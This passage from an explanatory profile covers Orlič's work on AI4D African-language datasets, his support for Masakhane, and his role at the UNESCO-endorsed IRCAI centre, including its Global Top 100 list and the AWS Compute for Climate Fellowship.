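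Zindi had trouble with the accents and special characters, as its staff member Amy_Bray explained in *Error metric fixed and leaderboard rescored* (2021). On 5 May, Zindi switched to ROUGE-1, which counts shared words regardless of order, and rescored every entry. Amy_Bray posted the same notice for the Ewe and Fongbe competition, so the BLEU score of 0.35 in that contest's final report is suspect too.

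The dataset was much better than its leaderboard. Adelani and colleagues first trained a system on about 490,000 religious sentence pairs, and it scored 10.8 BLEU when translating into English. Adding the 10,070 new pairs, about 2% of the combined total, raised the score to 14.0. Their best system for translating into Yorùbá scored 12.4 against Google's 3.7, though much of Google's deficit came from its handling of accents. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) reports the largest gains on software text, which the religious collections do not contain.

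Scoring translations automatically is still a problem for African languages. *Evaluating WMT 2025 Metrics Shared Task Submissions on the SSA-MTE African Challenge Set* (Li, Ali and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic measures with human judgements on 11 language pairs. Most of these measures had a correlation with the human judgements below 0.4, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

### Who did the work

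Orlič wrote the final report and, as K4A's chief operations officer, presumably managed the grant. His European Commission biography describes a shift from European to African languages and credits him with "commissioning" research, which seems accurate. He is third of the 18 authors on the programme's joint paper but is not an author of the MENYO-20k paper.

Kathleen Siminyu, who worked for AI4D Africa, probably had more to do with the design of the language work. She is first author of the joint paper and of the earlier one on the dataset contest, which she wrote with Sackey Freshia, Jade Abbott and Vukosi Marivate. The African teams and the translators they hired created the datasets. These teams included groups from the University of Malawi and iCompass, a company that worked on the Tunisian data.

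Masakhane came before the outreach project and did not depend on it to exist. According to *Masakhane* (2020), researchers founded it at the Deep Learning Indaba in 2019 as an open, online effort to build machine translation for African languages. By the time of the Yorùbá competition, it had more than 400 members from over 30 African countries. People without formal scientific training could take part in published research by contributing translations, data or evaluations.

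K4A's claim to a share in Masakhane's best-known prize is weak. In the summary of their report, Orlic and colleagues wrote that the project had received the Wikimedia Foundation's 2021 Research Award of the Year for its "combined efforts to support Masakhane". They later wrote that the award went to a paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), and to the Masakhane community. IDRC's library entry for the report, under Orlic (2021), *Outreach programme to strengthen the AI4D network*, omits the mention of support and names the project as a recipient of the award. The project did have a connection to the winning paper, which lists "AI4Dev" among more than thirty affiliations, but it can fairly claim only to have supported some of the winners.

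K4A's help with funding is easier to document. Orlič and colleagues credited the AI4D work with helping Masakhane get grants from the Lacuna Fund, which pays for datasets in poorer countries. One grant was for translating African research papers and another for labelling names and parts of speech in African languages. K4A appears to have received and paid out funds on the community's behalf, given the £257,976 in its accounts. Such work seldom earns anyone authorship of a paper, but it may be K4A's most important contribution to Masakhane.

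### AI4D and African language data since 2021

AI4D grew far beyond the outreach project. IDRC's *Artificial Intelligence for Development* puts the first African programme, run with Sida from 2020 to 2025, at 20 million Canadian dollars. The programme funded policy research centres, three university laboratories and nearly 100 local innovations. A successor with Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) runs to 2029, has more than 100 million Canadian dollars and also covers parts of Asia and the Pacific. The FCDO gave the successor an A+ in an annual review, but the review covered a year spent mostly on designing projects and finding partners.

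Funding for language work has also grown. In February 2025 a group of donors including IDRC and the Gates Foundation pledged $10 million for African languages in AI, as Cheney reported in *Donors commit $10M to include African languages in AI models* (2025). Masakhane was in talks to become a hub for the research. A Gates Foundation official estimated that about 40 languages would need $50 million over four years, or $1.25 million each. The AI4D fellows had tiny sums by comparison, which helps to explain why their datasets were also tiny.

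Cheney also cites a study for IDRC that found over 2,500 times more English data on the internet than data in all African languages combined. *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025) describes a surge of work over the previous five years but finds it concentrated in a handful of countries, among them South Africa, Nigeria, Ethiopia, Kenya and Ghana. Fongbe, one of the fellowship's nine languages, is spoken mainly in Benin, which isn't one of those five. Five years after the fellowship, *A Survey of Text and Speech Resources for Hausa and Fongbe* (2026) still documented gaps in Fongbe data. It cites the AI4D paper that Orlič co-wrote.

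## Running IRCAI, and what Orlič has said about AI

### What "under the auspices of UNESCO" means

IRCAI is a "category 2" centre, so UNESCO endorses its work but does not own it or pay for its upkeep. Slovenia's official gazette, Uradni list, published the full terms with the law that ratified them, *Zakon o ratifikaciji Sporazuma med Vlado Republike Slovenije in Organizacijo Združenih narodov* (2020). Slovenia agreed to provide the premises, administrative staff and resources the centre needs to function. UNESCO may choose to lend experts or staff if its budget allows, but it is not legally responsible for anything the centre does. IRCAI may put "under the auspices of UNESCO" after its name and use UNESCO's logo.

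UNESCO has little formal influence over the centre. It holds one seat on a governing board of at most nine, while the Slovenian government, the national UNESCO commission, JSI and Slovenian universities hold five between them. However, UNESCO can evaluate the centre at any time, and either side can end the agreement with about a month's notice. *Top 100 2025*, a public announcement by Orlič and IRCAI's communications manager, called the centre "a major AI arm for UNESCO" (Orlic and Polajnar, 2026), which makes the tie sound closer than it is.

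IRCAI (2020) described itself as "partially" funded directly by Slovenia. This fits the agreement if the state pays for the core operation and the centre raises the rest through project grants, as JSI's researchers have long done.

The agreement gives IRCAI eight objectives, including research, training, policy advice and open tools for the SDGs. One puts special emphasis on Africa, where K4A was already running its language programme.

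IRCAI's first term was six years from October 2020. IRCAI (2026) reported that JSI's director, Leon Cizelj, spoke of an eight-year extension at the centre's anniversary in May 2026. If the new term directly follows the first, IRCAI will keep its status until 2034.

### From the 2018 proposal to the 2021 launch

The proposal grew out of Slovenia's work in open education. After the World OER Congress of 2017, the education ministry wanted to build on the attention the country had won, and in May 2018 it adopted a plan for an AI centre. The Slovenian delegation told other EU governments in a note, the Council of the EU's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the auspices of UNESCO* (2019), that UNESCO's leadership had responded well in November 2018 and asked for a more detailed proposal. According to UNESCO's *Establishment in Slovenia, of an International Research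 Centre on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a technical mission assessed the plan in January 2019, and the Executive Board then recommended it to the General Conference, where all member states vote.

According to the Slovenian note, JSI would create IRCAI by converting its existing Centre for Knowledge Transfer in Information Technologies. That centre had set up VideoLectures.Net, and Orlič worked there in 2010, so his move to IRCAI was partly a return to his old workplace.

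All 193 member states approved the centre on 26 November 2019, according to GOV.SI's *Signing of the agreement to establish an International AI Research Centre* (2020). Slovenia's education minister and a UNESCO assistant director-general signed the agreement in Paris on 5 March 2020. The National Assembly ratified it on 9 July, and it came into force on 1 October. The vote was 81 to none, according to The Slovenia's *UNESCO opens Artificial Intelligence center in Ljubljana*. Gašper Hrastelj of the national UNESCO commission led the negotiations at home and abroad, according to Kongres Magazine.

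IRCAI started work before its paperwork was complete. In July 2020 it ran an online consultation on UNESCO's planned Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, with 74 experts from 25 countries. UNESCO then asked it to analyse the results of all the regional consultations. When IRCAI formally launched on 29 and 30 March 2021, UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, thanked the team for its part in the consultation.

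More than 1,000 people from over 50 countries registered for the launch, according to GOV.SI's *The launch event of IRCAI* (2021). Shawe-Taylor, the centre's director, presented its history and first results. The government's account does not mention Orlič.

### Orlič's place in the centre

The earliest dated evidence that Orlič was IRCAI's chief operations officer is his biography from the Brazilian workshop of October 2021. He first appears in the post on IRCAI's own pages at an online event on 18 February, evidently in 2022, since the programme looks back on the centre's 2021 events. He could have started well before October 2021.

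Orlič ranks below Shawe-Taylor and Jermol in a team of 23. The agreement with UNESCO does not mention a chief operations officer. The director reports to the governing board, which approves the work plan and the list of staff posts. IRCAI lists Senja Požar as finance lead and two other people under centre management, although a title like Orlič's often covers finance and administration. João Pita Costa is head of research. Orlič's documented work is mostly on the centre's public programmes, meaning its list of AI projects, its award and its fellowship with Amazon.

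In that role, Orlič has spoken at IRCAI's *World Series events on AI*. At the February 2022 event, which IRCAI held with Slovenia's mission to the UN, he presented the analysis of the first Global Top 100 list and announced that the researcher Adriana Eufrosina Bora had won the centre's AI award. That July he closed another UN side event by announcing the next call for projects.

On 4 May 2023, Orlič moderated the opening of a side event at the UN's annual forum on science, technology and innovation. IRCAI and Slovenia's mission in New York hosted the event, which IRCAI lists as online. He introduced Slovenia's ambassador, its science minister, a UNESCO assistant director-general and the president of the UN's Economic and Social Council. Thirteen project presentations followed, most of them about three minutes long. He then announced the AI award and ran the question session.

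Like Orlič, Mihajela Črnko, who handles the centre's international relations, represents it in public. IRCAI (2026) reported that she spoke for it at a science diplomacy symposium in Jordan in October 2026 and on a panel in Ljubljana that November.

### The Global Top 100

The Global Top 100 is a list of AI projects that IRCAI considers useful for the SDGs. IRCAI launched it in 2021 and called the 2025 round the third edition (IRCAI, 2025). A call for 2023 was also advertised at the May 2023 event, but it apparently never led to a separate list.

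Almost anyone with a relevant project can apply. For 2025 IRCAI invited everything from early prototypes to products ready for the market, and the entrants included research groups, startups, established companies, charities and public institutions. Reviewers assessed them under four headings, which Orlic and Polajnar set out:

- **AI and science:** how much the project depends on AI, with a proof of concept or a research paper as evidence.
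- **SDGs:** its effect on the relevant goals, measured by performance indicators or through systems that improve them.
- **Business:** whether there is a need for the product, whether it can last, and what the team is like.
- **Ethics:** transparency, privacy and accountability, and the technical and environmental sustainability of the model.

The same four themes were already in use in 2022. IRCAI makes the final decisions and rates the projects as outstanding, excellent, promising or early-stage. It did not say in its 2026 announcements how much each heading counts or who the reviewers were.

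The 2025 list, published in February 2026, has 100 projects, and the applicants came from more than 30 countries. Orlič and Polajnar wrote that the centre had received more and better proposals than before, but they did not say how many, so outsiders cannot tell how selective the list is.

A listing is also weak evidence of results. IRCAI's *Top 100* (2026) says the centre judged projects partly on their "potential for tangible impact by the end of 2025". A listed project may therefore not have helped anyone yet, and the early-stage category is for such projects. IRCAI did not mention site visits, independent tests or checks on what earlier winners later achieved.

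One of the outstanding projects, Child Growth Monitor, is a phone app that detects malnutrition from video of a child. Its place on the list suggests that reviewers found the idea credible and reasonably mature, but before using it a clinic would need to know how many malnourished children the app misses. IRCAI also repeated a claim it should have questioned, that HumanAI, a Spanish tool that rates 35 social and emotional skills from a person's writing, gives "bias-free insights" for education and employability. That would be a remarkable achievement for any such tool, and IRCAI offered no evidence for it.

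There is also a possible conflict of interest. Zindi, which ran the AI4D translation competitions for K4A, received a special mention in 2025. Zindi is a large platform and may well have earned the mention. But people at IRCAI have worked with many African AI groups, and the centre should publish a rule for handling entries from former partners.

The list makes more sense as publicity. Orlič and Polajnar said their announcement aimed for "positive press reviews and public exposure", and listed projects use the list for publicity too. When Climate Policy Radar, a British group that makes climate laws and policies searchable, announced an earlier "Excellent" rating, it said it was among the world's most promising projects of its kind. Its rating rose to "outstanding" in 2025.

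Small teams far from the main technology centres probably gain the most from this. Four of the first 12 projects IRCAI presented in 2026 are African, and three of those work on language. uLearn produces science lessons in Nigerian languages, ToumAI builds voice services for African languages and dialects, and Ishara AI translates Kenyan Sign Language. The choice fits Orlič's interests, though there is no sign that he made it.

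### The Compute for Climate Fellowship

Orlič's most visible work in 2025 was for the Compute for Climate Fellowship, which IRCAI runs with Amazon Web Services (AWS). The fellowship pays for startups to build a first working version of a climate technology, preferably within two or three months. AWS supplies computing credits and engineers, and IRCAI supplies scientific advice.

The programme took four startups in 2023 and eight in 2024. For 2025 the partners planned to take 20, with up to $4 million in credits, according to Amazon's *IRCAI and AWS expand the Compute for Climate Fellowship program* (2025). They chose 23. For the smaller 2026 round, AWS offered up to $2 million for at most 10 startups, still up to $200,000 each on average.

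The credits are valuable to young companies that need a lot of computing power. Realta Fusion, an American startup, used them to simulate plasma stability. Only a handful of supercomputers could otherwise run these simulations, and the ones available to Realta had long waiting lists. Smartex, which inspects textiles with AI and had presented at the May 2023 event, said the fellowship had helped it expand. Both accounts are testimonials from Amazon's press releases. Amazon also benefits, since startups that build on its cloud may stay as paying customers.

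The fellowship has been much less global than the Top 100. Amazon's *IRCAI and AWS select 23 new startups* (2025) lists 12 American companies, five British, two each from Australia and Canada, and one each from France and Kenya. The Kenyan company, Amini, was the only one from Africa, which IRCAI's agreement with UNESCO singles out for support. Climate startups that need a lot of computing may be concentrated in rich countries, but in that case the fellowship does little to help IRCAI support Africa.

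Rejected applicants could receive up to $5,000 in credits and an invitation to join the "IRCAI Industrial Club". PASCAL had an Industrial Club too.

### What Orlič has said about AI

Orlič's recent public statements on AI are mostly short quotations in Amazon's press releases. In Amazon's *Compute for Climate Fellowship announces eight new startups* (2024), he said that the climate crisis "demands innovative, cross-sector solutions" and called for partnerships between industry, government and researchers. In July 2025 he said almost the same thing, using the phrase "bold, interdisciplinary solutions". Both quotations begin with "At IRCAI, we", and press offices often draft such statements, so the quotations are better evidence of the centre's message than of his own views.

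The March 2025 quotation sounds a little more like him. He said of the programme's first two years, "It wasn't simple", and added that the partners had managed to "supercharge" the startups with resources and knowledge. He argued that innovation happens when bold ideas get the right support. That is a manager's view of AI, in which good ideas already exist but computing power, money and expert help are scarce. He held a similar view in 2014, when he thought open education had plenty of projects but lacked a place to try them out together.

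He did not discuss AI's own energy use in either 2025 statement. IRCAI was already familiar with the subject, having helped to organise a discussion in Geneva in October 2021 on the environmental impact of digital technology. It also coordinates RAIDO, a European research project on "green AI". A three-sentence quotation leaves little room for the subject, but his case for AI as a climate tool is incomplete without it.

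Orlič and Polajnar wrote that using AI for the SDGs was "no longer a novelty" and had become a thriving field. They based this on the projects submitted to the Top 100, which show that many people are building such tools but not whether the tools help achieve the goals.

His views on language are easier to find in his older work than in recent statements. In his 2014 slides, he argued for translating lectures, and in the 2021 report on AI4D, he and his co-authors openly acknowledged how little the new African datasets could do. The European Commission profile describes him as committed to "global linguistic inclusivity" and credits him with supporting a study of why people build African language technology and the problems they face. The wording is a biographer's, though he may have supplied it, and it is consistent with his work but includes no argument of his own.

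A search in English and Slovenian found no statement by Orlič on AI regulation or on the risks of advanced AI.

In September 2026, after leading technology executives called for slower development of advanced AI, IRCAI (2026) argued that the world needed "not less science" but much more research into developing AI safely, ethically and in the public interest. IRCAI named no author in its summary of this position, so it should not be attributed to Orlič. The contrast between slower development and more research is too simple, because a company can slow down the training of more powerful systems and spend more on safety research at the same time.

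His colleagues have spoken under their own names about the risks of AI, mainly in education. In an interview that IRCAI posted in February 2025, Jermol said that people need critical thinking to avoid becoming "victims of AI". At the 2026 anniversary, Wayne Holmes, who holds a UNESCO chair at IRCAI, and Kyungmee Lee of Seoul National University said that AI should support teachers and learners without replacing human thinking or a teacher's judgement.
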